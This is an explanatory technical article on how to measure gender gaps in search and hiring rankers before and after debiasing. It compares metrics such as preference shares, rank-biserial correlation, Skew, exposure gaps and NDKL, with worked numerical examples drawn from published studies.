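# Measuring whether debiasing has worked in a ranking system: gender gap metrics, averaging and the choice of test categories

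## What a gender gap in a ranking is and what debiasing should change

A ranking system orders a pool of items in response to a request. Search engines rank web pages, and some hiring tools rank job applicants. Such a system has a gender bias when it places people of one gender, or material about them, above equally suitable people of another gender or material about them. Debiasing means reducing that preference. To find out whether debiasing has worked, engineers measure the preference before and after they change the system.

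### The ranker and the query

The ranker is the model that orders the documents. In *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) describe how it gives each query-document pair a relevance score and then sorts the documents from highest score to lowest, so the score alone determines a document's position. Training raises the scores of documents that answer the query.

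The query "how to become ceo" comes from *Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2023), a test set that holds each document in male, female and neutral wording. The male version of one document is titled "What enables some men to become CEOs?" The female version replaces "men" with "women" and the neutral version with "people", and the short texts below the titles differ only in the matching words. All three answer the query equally well. Suppose a ranker scores the male text at 8.1 and the female text at 7.6. The query doesn't mention gender, so the difference cannot come from what the searcher asked for. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) requires that, for queries like this one or "salary negotiation tips", swapping the gendered words in otherwise identical content not change the ranking.

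The requirement holds only for gender-neutral queries, which neither name nor imply a gender. Someone who types "earliest pregnancy symptoms" should get pages about women. For *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) therefore had crowd workers sort 3,750 queries from Bing's search logs. The workers marked 1,202 as male ("who was the king of ancient rome"), 742 as female and 41 as referring to other or multiple genders, and the study measured bias only on the remaining 1,765.

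Many of those 1,765 queries, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect", are harmless whichever way the results lean. *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl, 2021) added a second filter. Two researchers kept a query only if both thought biased results would be socially problematic, for instance because they could reinforce expectations about careers or caring for children. That left 215 queries from the same source, including "how important is a governor?" and "when do babies start eating whole foods". This filter depends on the researchers' judgement, and others might have chosen different queries.

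### The gap and its sign

A gap is the value of a measure for male items minus its value for female items. For the scores above, the gap is 8.1 − 7.6 = +0.5. A positive gap favours male items and a negative gap favours female ones. The unit depends on the measure and may be points of relevance score, gendered words per document, or percentage points.

A hiring audit shows why a gender gap should be reported with its sign. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave thirteen language models pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone screen. They subtracted the women's callback rate from the men's, so a positive gap favours men. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, had a gap of +1.92 percentage points. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. The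 models made yes-or-no decisions rather than ranked lists, but the subtraction is the same. Without signs, GPT-3.5 (+1.92) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (−2.12) would appear to have the same bias, although they favoured opposite genders.

Papers differ in the order of subtraction. Rekabsaz and Schedl use male minus female. Afzali and colleagues adopt their metric but print it as female minus male. They report +0.062 for BM25, an older ranking formula that matches the words of the query. Rekabsaz and Schedl found +0.076 for BM25 on the same 1,765 queries, with slightly different settings, and interpreted it as a lean towards men. Under the printed formulas, the two results have opposite leans. A mistake in the later formula is the more likely explanation, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm it. Anyone who compares gaps across publications should first check the order of subtraction, if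 possible against a ranker whose lean is already known.

Measuring the gap by subtracting one value from another also assumes that there are exactly two genders. Nearly all the datasets in this field treat gender as male or female. Pinney, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Much Ado About Gender*, reviewed research on search and recommendation from 2017 to 2021 and found 73 papers that used a gender variable. The variable was purely binary in 62 of them, and none of the 73 had a category that affirmed non-binary identities. Krieg and colleagues explain their binary categories by the lack of English vocabulary for marking other genders in a text, and concede that their choice may strengthen the belief that people fall into two classes. Rekabsaz and Schedl cite technical constraints. The neutral versions of documents don't represent non-binary people, because they mention no gender at all. A ranker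 could therefore push every page about non-binary people to the bottom of its results and still have a gap of zero. Pinney and colleagues know of few exceptions to the binary treatment of gender. One is the TREC Fair Ranking track, a shared evaluation exercise, which records non-binary identities for the subjects of Wikipedia biographies where the data exist.

### Two harms

A gap can indicate two kinds of harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) separates them using terms that go back to Solon Barocas and co-authors. Representational harm arises when a system's output affects how people see a social group and thereby affects the group's standing. The usual example is an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. Searchers get a skewed impression of doctors, and the harm falls on the people the results depict, whom *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement*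 (2020) calls the information subjects. In the governor query above, a neural ranker placed second a passage that refers to the governor as "he" throughout.

The order of results matters because people trust the top results. *Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment in which biased search rankings shifted the voting preferences of people unfamiliar with the candidates by 20% or more. That figure comes from politics and can't be assumed to apply to gender stereotypes, but rankings influence opinion in the same way in both cases.

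Allocational harm is the loss of an opportunity or a resource. It can occur in a ranking when the ranked items are people, or stand for people, and a place near the top is worth having. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2021) call this distributional harm in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*. They stress that places in a ranking are rivalrous, because only one item can have the first position. If a recruiter reads the first ten of 200 applications, the applicant in eleventh place gets no more attention than the one in last place. Courts have begun to hear such complaints. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

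The same gap in scores can matter a great deal for one harm and hardly at all for the other. A difference of 0.01 excludes the lower-scoring applicant if the cutoff falls between the two scores, while a difference of 0.5 has no effect if both applicants are well above the cutoff. For a searcher who reads down a page of results, the harm depends on the mix of content near the top. An evaluator who reports a gap should therefore say which harm it is meant to track.

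### The ranker's preference and the collection's imbalance

Skewed results do not prove that the ranker is at fault. Rekabsaz and colleagues imagine a collection in which every document containing "nurse" refers to the nurse as a woman. Any ranker will then return female results for "nurse".

Kulshrestha and colleagues separate the two sources with a subtraction, which they devised for political searches on Twitter. Input bias is what a user would see if the system showed relevant items in random order. Output bias is what the user sees in the actual ranking. The difference is the ranker's own contribution:

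ranking bias = output bias − input bias

The same calculation can be applied to gender, shown here without the extra weight that they give to higher positions. Suppose 100 pages are relevant to a query, 70 about men and 30 about women. Ten of these pages chosen at random would include, on average, seven about men and three about women, a gap of +40 percentage points. If the ranker's first ten include nine about men and one about women, the output gap is +80. The collection accounts for 40 of those points and the ranker for the other 40.

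Rekabsaz and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on their 215 queries. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most balanced or neutral content. It measures how gendered the results are but not in which direction. The candidate passages scored 0.948 in random order. BM25 scored 0.786, and two small rankers built on the neural language model BERT scored 0.852 and 0.854. The candidate passages were therefore close to balanced, and the rankers introduced most of the skew. Rekabsaz and colleagues then retrained the BERT rankers against a second network, which was trained to detect gendered content from the ranker's internal representation of query and document. The retrained rankers scored 0.915 and 0.931. Retraining therefore closed about two thirds of the distance to random order for the first ranker and four fifths for the second.

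How far debiasing should go depends on which of two goals the engineers have. The first is a ranker that is indifferent to gender, which is all that Chen and colleagues' swapping test requires. Such a ranker would still show about seven pages on men and three on women in the example above, because the collection holds them in that proportion. Rekabsaz and colleagues go further and say that a fair system should answer a sensitive query with balanced content or content without gender. With a 70–30 collection and no neutral pages, a ranker can reach five and five only by favouring pages about women, and it would then fail the swapping test. No single gap can therefore show that both goals have been met. Debiasing in the narrow sense means changing the ranker or its training to reduce the ranker's own preference, which serves the first goal.

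Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge that their metrics do not subtract the collection's share of the gap. They argue that this does not matter when every ranker works on the same collection, and the same argument applies to comparisons before and after debiasing. But it does not justify attributing the size of the gap to the ranker.

### From item scores to one reported number

An evaluation usually takes several steps to summarize a ranker's gender gap in one number. The ranker scores the items for each query, and the evaluator computes a gap from the scores or positions. The evaluator then averages the gaps within each test category, which is a group of queries on one topic, such as career or child care, and averages the category results into one number. The evaluator repeats these steps with the debiased ranker and compares the two numbers.

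Suppose there are two test categories, career and child care, with twenty queries each, and every query comes with a male and a female version of the same text. In career, the debiased ranker puts the male version first for 12 queries (60%) and the female version first for 8 (40%), a gap of +20 points. In child care the counts are reversed, so the gap is −20 points. The average gap is zero, but the ranker still puts the male version first more often for career and the female version first more often for child care, which is the stereotype that debiasing should have removed.

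This result could plausibly arise if the original ranker favoured men by 40 points in career and had no preference in child care, and debiasing then moved every category 20 points towards women.

| | Career | Child care | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | +40 | 0 | +20 |
| After debiasing | +20 | −20 | 0 |

The reported gap would fall from 20 points to zero. The career gap did halve, but a previously fair category is now biased, and the sizes of the two gaps still add up to 40 points. Some debiasing methods do push in one direction. *Debiasing Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Models* (Sundararaman and Subramanian, 2022) penalises a model when it favours male over female. Chen and colleagues added a fixed quantity to the late layers of a ranker and found that scores shifted towards the female versions of documents, or towards the male versions when they reversed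 the sign of that quantity.

Opposite gender gaps also cancel out in experiments with hiring models. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026 had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and examined how models screened them. The average gender gap in screening was near zero, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), which relays a report from Bocconi University. But women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) describes the study's biases as reflecting structural inequalities in the labour market, which is consistent with the gap changing direction between occupations.

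Real applications show the same effect for race. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor's algorithms. Earlier work had pooled the vendor's data and found little adverse impact. The paper analyzed each position separately and found that 25.87% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where outcomes met the standard for adverse impact under US employment law.

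In search, the choice of queries can make gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Rekabsaz and Schedl drew their queries from those whose results leaned furthest towards men and those whose results leaned furthest towards women, then averaged the signed gaps of the gender-neutral ones. Their figure for one BERT ranker, +0.096 over the first ten results, is therefore what remained after opposite gaps had offset each other. They note that such an average does not reflect how the gaps of individual queries are distributed.

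## Comparing male and female versions of the same document

Documents about men and documents about women usually differ in more than gender. They may differ in length, age, style and how well they answer the query, and any of these can change the score. A paired test removes these differences by comparing two versions of one document that differ only in their gender words, like the male and female CEO texts above.

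Economists first used this method in correspondence studies, where they answer job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differ only in a signal such as the applicant's name. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) applied it to software that matches freelancers with projects. They used a language model to write 669 "counterfactual twins" of freelancer profiles, with the same skills and experience as the originals but the opposite gender wording.

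### The Grep-BiasIR test set

Several studies of search rankers use Grep-BiasIR, a test set of 118 gender-neutral queries, such as "how to become ceo", in seven categories.

| Category | Queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and relationships | 23 | dependency in relationships |
| Career | 20 | how to become ceo |
| Physical capabilities | 19 | best athletes of all time |
| Domestic work | 15 | appreciation of cooking and cleaning |
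| Appearance | 14 | what is considered plus size |
| Child care | 14 | when do babies start eating whole foods |
| Cognitive capabilities | 12 | what is the IQ of a gifted person |

The published category counts add up to 117, one fewer than the stated total. The categories are so small that a single document can change a result by four to eight percentage points.

Each query comes with one relevant and one non-relevant document. Krieg and colleagues took the relevant documents from Google's results for the query, and either took the non-relevant ones from the same results or wrote them. Each document has a female, a male and a neutral version, which makes 708 texts in total. For the query "career opportunities nurse", the female version of the relevant document recommends nursing to women because nurses are in demand, well paid and secure in their jobs. The male version recommends it to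 men for the same reasons. The neutral version addresses the reader as "you" in the title and mentions no group in the text. The non-relevant document for the CEO query discusses work-life balance among construction workers.

Two reviewers also labelled each query with the gender that a common stereotype would link to it. "How to easily clean at home", for example, is labelled female. Where the reviewers disagreed, the label is "unspecified". These labels let an evaluator check whether a ranker's gaps follow the stereotypes or run against them. The labels reflect a particular outlook, since the query writer and both reviewers are women with a Western background. Krieg and colleagues acknowledge that some stereotypes may be out of date.

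The neutral versions do not always match the gendered ones word for word. The neutral nursing text is shorter because it leaves out "for women". Chen and colleagues needed versions of equal length for their analysis, so they edited the set, for example changing "9 triggers of hair loss" to "9 triggers of adult hair loss" to match the male and female titles. Without such edits, a score difference between a neutral and a gendered version may partly reflect length. The male and female versions are easier to match because "men" and "women" can be swapped.

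### Three measures from one set of scores

The ranker gives each document three scores, one per version. Here are invented scores for five documents:

| Document | Male | Female | Neutral | Highest | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 7.6 | 7.9 | male | +0.5 |
| B | 6.4 | 6.3 | 6.8 | neutral | +0.1 |
| C | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.5 | neutral | +0.1 |
| D | 5.9 | 5.8 | 6.0 | neutral | +0.1 |
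| E | 6.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 | female | −1.3 |

The preference share of a version is the fraction of documents for which that version scores highest. Here the male share M and the female share F are both 1/5 and the neutral share is 3/5, so the gap, M − F, is zero. Chen and colleagues use the similar term "preference rate" when comparing only two versions at a time, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

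The mean score gap is the average of the last column. It is −0.1, which favours women, and is due to document E alone.

The rank-biserial correlation considers only which version of each pair scores higher:

rank-biserial correlation = share of pairs with the male version higher − share of pairs with the female version higher

This measure runs from −1 to +1. The male version scores higher in four pairs out of five, so the result is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, a strong lean towards men. The same fifteen scores can therefore show a lean towards women, towards neither gender or towards men, depending on the measure. An evaluator who chose the measure after seeing the scores could report any of these three results.

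Mean score gaps are also hard to compare between rankers, because rankers use different scales. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) measured the similarity between biographies of men and women in the same profession using several embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and compare them. The average similarity was 0.38 for LaBSE and 0.78 for E5-Base. Yadav attributes much of that difference to the way each model spreads out texts in general, not to gender. A gap of 0.01 therefore does not mean the same thing in both models.

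Debiasing can also change the scale of the scores. If it halved every score, the mean score gap would halve too, although no document would change places. The rank-biserial correlation doesn't change when every score is multiplied by the same positive factor. Yadav found a related problem when comparing a retrained model with its original. The retrained model looked more biased, but the difference became unstable, and sometimes changed sign, after Yadav removed patterns that all the texts shared.

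### When the neutral version wins

The preference gap depends on how often the neutral version wins, as two sets of shares show:

| | Male | Female | Neutral | Gap (M − F) | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | +20 points | +50% |
| After debiasing | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | +10 points | +50% |

Male wins outnumber female wins by three to one both before and after debiasing. The gap between them has halved only because there are more neutral wins.

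The conditional gap corrects for this by leaving the neutral wins out:

conditional gap = (M − F) / (M + F)

Before debiasing it is 0.20/0.40, and afterwards 0.10/0.20. Both come to 50%, so the balance between male and female wins has not moved.

A neutral version can win for reasons unrelated to gender bias in the ranker. Chen and colleagues tested five small retrieval models on Grep-BiasIR and found that gendered versions tended to score below neutral ones. Where the difference was largest, the neutral word often appeared in the query itself, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?" The models give higher scores to documents that share words with the query, so the neutral version had an advantage over both gendered ones. Grep-BiasIR uses "partner", "parent", "parental" and "person" as neutral substitutes, and its queries include "what defines a bad parent", "shy person" and "parental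 leave in germany". Rewording those queries could change the neutral share, and with it the preference gap, without any change to the ranker.

Whether the halved gap counts as progress depends on the type of harm. If a collection contains neutral pages, more neutral wins mean that searchers see fewer pages about men at the top, which reduces representational harm. The conditional gap is more informative for job applicants, because an applicant with a recognizably female name competes with applicants who have male names, and the ranking includes no neutral versions of either. A report that gives all three shares lets readers calculate both gaps.

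*Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Park, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure with the same structure. The system answers questions from retrieved articles, and each question has two correct answers, a man and a woman. The gap is the share of replies that name only the man minus the share that name only the woman, so the reply "Both" counts towards neither. More "Both" replies would shrink the gap even if the remaining replies still favoured men as heavily. That increase would be an improvement here, because "Both" is the right answer. The gap does not measure correctness, so Park and colleagues track the rate of correct replies separately.

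The conditional gap also loses information, because it ignores every document whose neutral version won. In the table of five documents it is zero, although the male version outscored the female one in four of the five. It can also be based on very few cases, such as only four documents in a category of twenty when the neutral share is 0.80. An evaluator who has the individual scores should compare the male and female versions directly, as the rank-biserial correlation does. The conditional gap is mainly useful to readers who have only the published shares.

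### Ties

The male and female versions of a document often get the same score when a model rates documents in whole numbers, but rarely when it calculates scores to many decimal places. Sundararaman and Subramanian dropped these ties from their study of a BERT ranker "to avoid diluting the bias".

Dropping ties from the gender gap calculation can hide the success of debiasing. Suppose that before debiasing, the male version wins for 60 out of 100 documents and the female version for 40, a gap of 20 percentage points. After debiasing, 80 documents tie, the male version wins for 12 and the female version for 8. The gap is 4 percentage points if ties are included. If they are dropped, it is 4 out of 20, or 20 percentage points, the same as before. Yet the gender words no longer make a difference for 80 documents, which is what debiasing was meant to achieve.

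Ties need different treatment from neutral wins because a tie is evidence that the ranker is indifferent between the male and female versions, while a neutral win doesn't show which of the two scored higher. The evaluator should therefore include ties in the total when calculating the gap between the two versions. The rank-biserial correlation does this as long as its shares are fractions of all pairs.

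Near-ties cause the opposite problem. Chen and colleagues found that many documents scored almost the same in all three versions, although male versions tended to score above female ones. A lead of 0.0001 counts as a full win in both the preference share and the rank-biserial correlation. Evaluators can treat differences below a small margin as ties, provided they set the margin before looking at the results.

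### Which measure tracks selection

A good measure of allocational harm should predict who gets selected. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) tested this with ten language models and two selection tasks.

In the résumé task, the models judged whether candidates suited one of four jobs. Each candidate's score was the probability that the model would answer "Yes". The researchers varied the names on the résumés to represent eight groups, men and women from each of four racial groups. They put one candidate from each group into a pool, selected the highest scorers, and repeated this 1,800 times. In the other task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by students from ten Asian countries and territories.

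The researchers then compared each bias measure with the demographic parity gap, which is the actual difference between two groups' selection rates. They also calculated the equal opportunity gap, which counts only qualified candidates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure rises and falls exactly in step with the demographic parity gap.

| Correlation with | Mean score gap | Rank-biserial correlation |
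|---|---|---|
| Résumés, demographic parity | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Résumés, equal opportunity | −0.02 | 0.88 |
| Essays, demographic parity | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Essays, equal opportunity | 0.70 | 0.89 |

For résumés, the mean score gap was almost useless as a guide to who got selected. Its correlation with demographic parity stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 as the number of candidates selected per pool rose from one to five.

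Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the shape of the score distributions explains the difference between the tasks. The essay grades were spread fairly evenly around the middle, while most résumé scores were bunched near the top, with a few extremely low ones. In an invented example, ten men all score 0.97, nine women score 0.98 and one woman scores 0.50. The mean score gap favours men, who average 0.970 to the women's 0.932. But the nine highest scorers are all women, so an employer who interviews the top five will meet no men. The rank-biserial correlation, which compares every man with every woman, is −0.8, and the negative sign correctly indicates that the ranking favours women.

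This calculation uses all 100 pairings, as Cyberey and colleagues do, whereas a paired test compares each document only with its own opposite-gender version. The extra pairings add no evidence because they reuse the same twenty people.

The rank-biserial correlation succeeds partly because both it and selection depend on the order of the candidates. The failure of the mean score gap is more informative, since auditors often report average differences. The study is limited as evidence about gender because it compared each group with white men, so race and gender vary together, and because the essay groups differ by native language or country. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the argument about skewed scores is arithmetic and applies to newer models whenever their scores bunch in the same way.

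The rank-biserial correlation does not measure how far an applicant moves in the ranking when the gender words change. If every male version scores slightly above its female version, the correlation is +1, even if no other applicant scores between the two. To measure the practical effect, an evaluator can put one version at a time into the full pool of applicants and count how many places apart the two versions rank.

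### Swapping the gender of the query

In some systems the query contains the gender information. For example, a job seeker may enter their current job title to get a list of similar jobs. In Spanish the title often indicates the searcher's gender, since a male lawyer is an *abogado* and a female lawyer an *abogada*. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) searched the same pool of job titles with the masculine and feminine forms of each title and compared the two lists. They tested five multilingual models in Spanish, German, French and Portuguese.

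The measure is called rank-biased overlap. At each depth d, the evaluator counts the items that appear in the top d of both lists and divides by d. The overlap score is a weighted average of these fractions, so identical lists score 1. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) gives the standard definition, in which depth d has weight (1 − p)p^(d−1). The persistence p, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall. With p = 0.9, the first ten depths carry 65% of the weight.

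The formula that García-Sardiña and colleagues print has no persistence parameter and gives every depth the same weight. *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015) calls this version average overlap. For example, the lists A, B, C and B, A, C share nothing at depth one, both items at depth two and all three at depth three, so the score is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. If the second list is A, C, B instead, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83. Disagreement at the top still lowers the score more, but the effect is weak in a long list. The Spanish pool has more than 2,000 titles, so the first ten depths account for less than half a percent of the average.

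García-Sardiña and colleagues also state that the lowest possible score for two orderings of the same items is 0.5, the score for a list and its reverse. Under the printed formula, a long list and its reverse score about 0.31. Two unrelated random orderings would score 0.5 on average.

The five models scored between 0.89 and 0.95 with masculine job titles in the pool, and between 0.83 and 0.95 with feminine titles. Every model therefore returned different lists for men and women, but if the calculation followed the printed formula, little can be learned from the averages about the first page of results. The "lawyer" pair, which had the lowest Spanish score for one of the models, is more informative. Eight of the top 20 results for *abogada* contained words such as "associate", "assistant" or "intern", compared with two for *abogado*.

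The researchers had to read the lists to discover this, because overlap measures how much two lists differ but not which gender got the better one.

Part of the difference may come from matching word endings. The lists in the lawyer example contained only masculine titles, so *abogado* matched many of them exactly and *abogada* matched none. The models' accuracy in Spanish fits this explanation. All five models ranked relevant jobs better for masculine queries when the pool had masculine titles, and four of the five did better for feminine queries when it had feminine titles. In French, though, masculine queries got better rankings with both pools, so word endings cannot be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, if a system stores its titles in the masculine, a woman who enters the feminine form of her job title gets the worse list.

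### Recent paired tests of language models

A large language model may show a different gender gap when it scores documents one at a time than when it compares several at once. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, a gap of −13.8 points. When the models rated each CV alone on a scale from 1 to 10, women scored only negligibly higher.

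Some re-rankers score each document separately, while others read a list of candidates together. A small gap in separate scoring does not guarantee a small gap in direct comparison, so a paired test should present documents the way the real system does. In direct comparisons, most of the models Rozado tested favoured whichever candidate came first. An evaluator who always listed the man first would mistake this order effect for a preference for men.

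The measured gap also depends on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across the models it tested, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. The gender difference was much larger in hiring decisions than in ratings of qualifications. The study also included applicants with the pronouns "they/them", which few paired tests do. The models generally rated these applicants' qualifications highest but showed no consistent preference for or against hiring them.

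Unlike "he" and "she", a name can also suggest age, class or a famous person, and any of these might affect the score. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese hiring, tested each résumé under twelve male and twelve female names so that no single name could produce the gap.

Results for embedding models depend on the language. Jouanneau and colleagues tested male and female versions of freelancer profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch. They report disparities in languages with grammatical gender, where a freelancer's gender can affect many words in a profile. An English-only test could miss these disparities. Models of similar size also differed markedly in how much the gender wording affected them, so size was no guide to fairness.

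### From pairs to real result pages

A paired test isolates the effect of gender words by holding everything else constant, but real documents contain other signs of gender. Jouanneau and colleagues note that their twins do not cover names, career gaps or occupational stereotypes. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tested nine embedding models on biographies with the explicit gender words removed, and found that some implicit gender cues remained. A ranker could therefore pass a test that swaps only pronouns and still mark down applicants who had taken time off to raise children.

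A paired test also doesn't show what searchers see, because a ranker whose scores don't depend on gender words still reproduces any imbalance in the collection. In many search systems, a re-ranker receives only the documents that an earlier stage has found, and a paired test of the re-ranker alone cannot detect an imbalance already in that list. Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026), in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, ran six re-rankers on complete result lists from Wikipedia. They measured relevance and how closely the attention going to different groups of articles matched a target, with groups based on gender, geography and six other attributes. In one setting, the best re-ranker raised the relevance score of the top ten results from 0.247 to 0.567, while the fairness score, where 1 is a perfect match, went from 0.338 to 0.333. All six re-rankers left the balance between groups roughly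 as they had found it.

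## Measuring gender balance in a whole list of results

A paired test compares versions of one document, but a searcher or recruiter sees a whole list. Metrics for whole lists use a gender label or a count of gendered words for each item in the ranker's real output, and compare the result with a target, usually an equal share for men and women. Researchers have proposed many such metrics, and the same list can count as balanced under one and biased under another.

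Suppose a list has six equally relevant items, in this order from top to bottom: male, male, female, male, female, female. The items could be job applicants, photographs, or web pages that each mention only men or only women. If the target is half male and half female, the list meets it by count, but the first two items are male and the last two are female.

### Counting items near the top

The simplest metric counts men and women among the first K results. Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023), in *VISOGENDER*, use it to test image search under the name Bias@K:

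Bias@K = (men in the top K − women in the top K) / (men and women in the top K)

Bias@K runs from −1, when all the gendered results are women, to +1, when all are men. For the six items, Bias@6 is zero and Bias@3 is (2 − 1)/3 = +0.33.

Skew compares a group's share of the top K with a target share. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, defined it for LinkedIn's search engine for recruiters:

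Skew@K for a group = ln (the group's share of the top K / the group's target share)

Men make up two thirds of the top three in the example, against a target of one half, so their Skew@3 is ln(4/3) = 0.29. The women's Skew@3 is ln(2/3) = −0.41. MaxSkew is the larger of the two values and MinSkew the smaller, so MaxSkew@3 is 0.29. Over all six items, both groups match their targets, so MaxSkew@6 is zero.

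Geyik and colleagues illustrate Skew with 32,000 qualified men and 48,000 qualified women, which gives targets of 40% and 60%. If the first 100 results include only 20 men, the men's Skew is ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69. The paper gives −0.3, the base-10 logarithm, although its formula uses the natural logarithm. The women's Skew is ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29. MaxSkew is therefore 0.29, the same as for the top three of the six-item list, where men had the advantage instead of women.

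Skew also differs from Bias@K in that it compares results with a target, whereas Bias@K always compares the two genders with each other. If a pool is 70% male and seven of the first ten results are men, Bias@10 is +0.4, but Skew with a target of 70% is zero. Skew therefore measures only the imbalance the ranker adds when the target matches the pool's shares, but measures any departure from an even split when the target is one half, whatever the pool contains.

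Both metrics depend heavily on K, as the six items show:

| K | Item at rank K | Men in top K | Bias@K | MaxSkew@K | KL divergence | Weight of rank K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | male | 1 of 1 | +1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.000 |
| 2 | male | 2 of 2 | +1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.631 |
| 3 | female | 2 of 3 | +0.33 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.500 |
| 4 | male | 3 of 4 | +0.50 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.431 |
| 5 | female | 3 of 5 | +0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.387 |
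| 6 | female | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 |

The last two columns are for the metrics in the next part. A recruiter who interviews the first two people on this list meets only men, while one who interviews all six meets as many women as men. Geyik and colleagues suggest matching K to the number of results on the first page, for example 25. The evaluator should choose K before seeing the results.

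### Giving more weight to higher ranks

Other metrics use the whole list but count the top more heavily. They need an assumption about how attention falls with rank. The usual one gives the item at rank i an exposure of 1/log₂(i + 1), which is the last column of the table. The exposure gap is then

exposure gap = (exposure of male items − exposure of female items) / total exposure

The male items are at ranks 1, 2 and 4 and have 1 + 0.631 + 0.431 = 2.062 units of exposure. The female items have 0.5 + 0.387 + 0.356 = 1.243. The exposure gap is the difference divided by the total, or 0.819/3.305 = +0.25. Men get 62% of the assumed attention and women 38%, although there are three of each. The gap differs from the count because the count treats first place and sixth place as equal. The count is the better measure for a reader who studies all six items with equal care, because the logarithmic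 formula assumes that attention falls with rank.

A gap of 0.25 is close to the maximum for a list of three men and three women, which is 0.29, reached when all three men come first. For a list of 100 with fifty of each, the maximum is about 0.23. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) tested eleven metrics in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* and found that the extreme values of nearly all of them change with the length of the list and the proportions of the two groups. Exposure gaps from lists of different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

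Schumacher and colleagues also use a version of the gap that divides each group's exposure by the group's size. For the example, this gives 2.062/3 − 1.243/3 = 0.27. They subtract the unprotected group's average from the protected group's, so the result would be negative with women as the protected group. This version works better when the groups differ in size. If four fifths of the applicants are men, men get most of the total exposure even in a random order, but the average man gets no more than the average woman.

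Some variants also divide by each group's average relevance, so that a group with more relevant items may receive more attention. The results of these variants depend on how the relevance scores are scaled. When Schumacher and colleagues added the same constant to every score in a set of Wikipedia articles, the result for two of five example queries changed from favouring one group to favouring the other, even though the order of the articles stayed the same.

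NDKL, short for normalized discounted cumulative Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the second metric that Geyik and colleagues proposed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of shares is from another:

divergence = male share × ln(male share / male target) + female share × ln(female share / female target)

The divergence is zero when the shares match their targets. When only one gender is present and the target is one half, it is ln 2 = 0.69. NDKL calculates the divergence for the top result, the top two results and so on down the list, then averages these values using the exposure weights. The example has an NDKL of 0.37.

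The first two ranks account for 92% of that total. The women lower down bring the later shares back into balance, but a balanced top six adds zero to the score, so what the top two added remains. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey, states more generally that advantages and disadvantages at different ranks do not cancel out in NDKL. If a list first favours men and then overshoots towards women, both stretches raise the score.

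Geyik and colleagues give zero as the ideal NDKL, but no list of six men and women can reach it when the target is one half, because the top result alone is always 100% one gender. Even a list of six that alternates between men and women scores 0.22, so the fair comparison for the 0.37 is with 0.22.

### Counting gendered words: RaB and ARaB

Unlike people and photographs, which can often be sorted into groups, most documents have no gender label. Rekabsaz and Schedl instead used two lists of 32 words each, with words such as "he", "man" and "him" for men and "she", "woman" and "her" for women. Each document gets a male magnitude and a female magnitude, calculated in one of two ways. The Boolean magnitude is 1 if any word from the list appears and 0 otherwise. The term-frequency magnitude is the sum of the logarithms of the listed words' counts.

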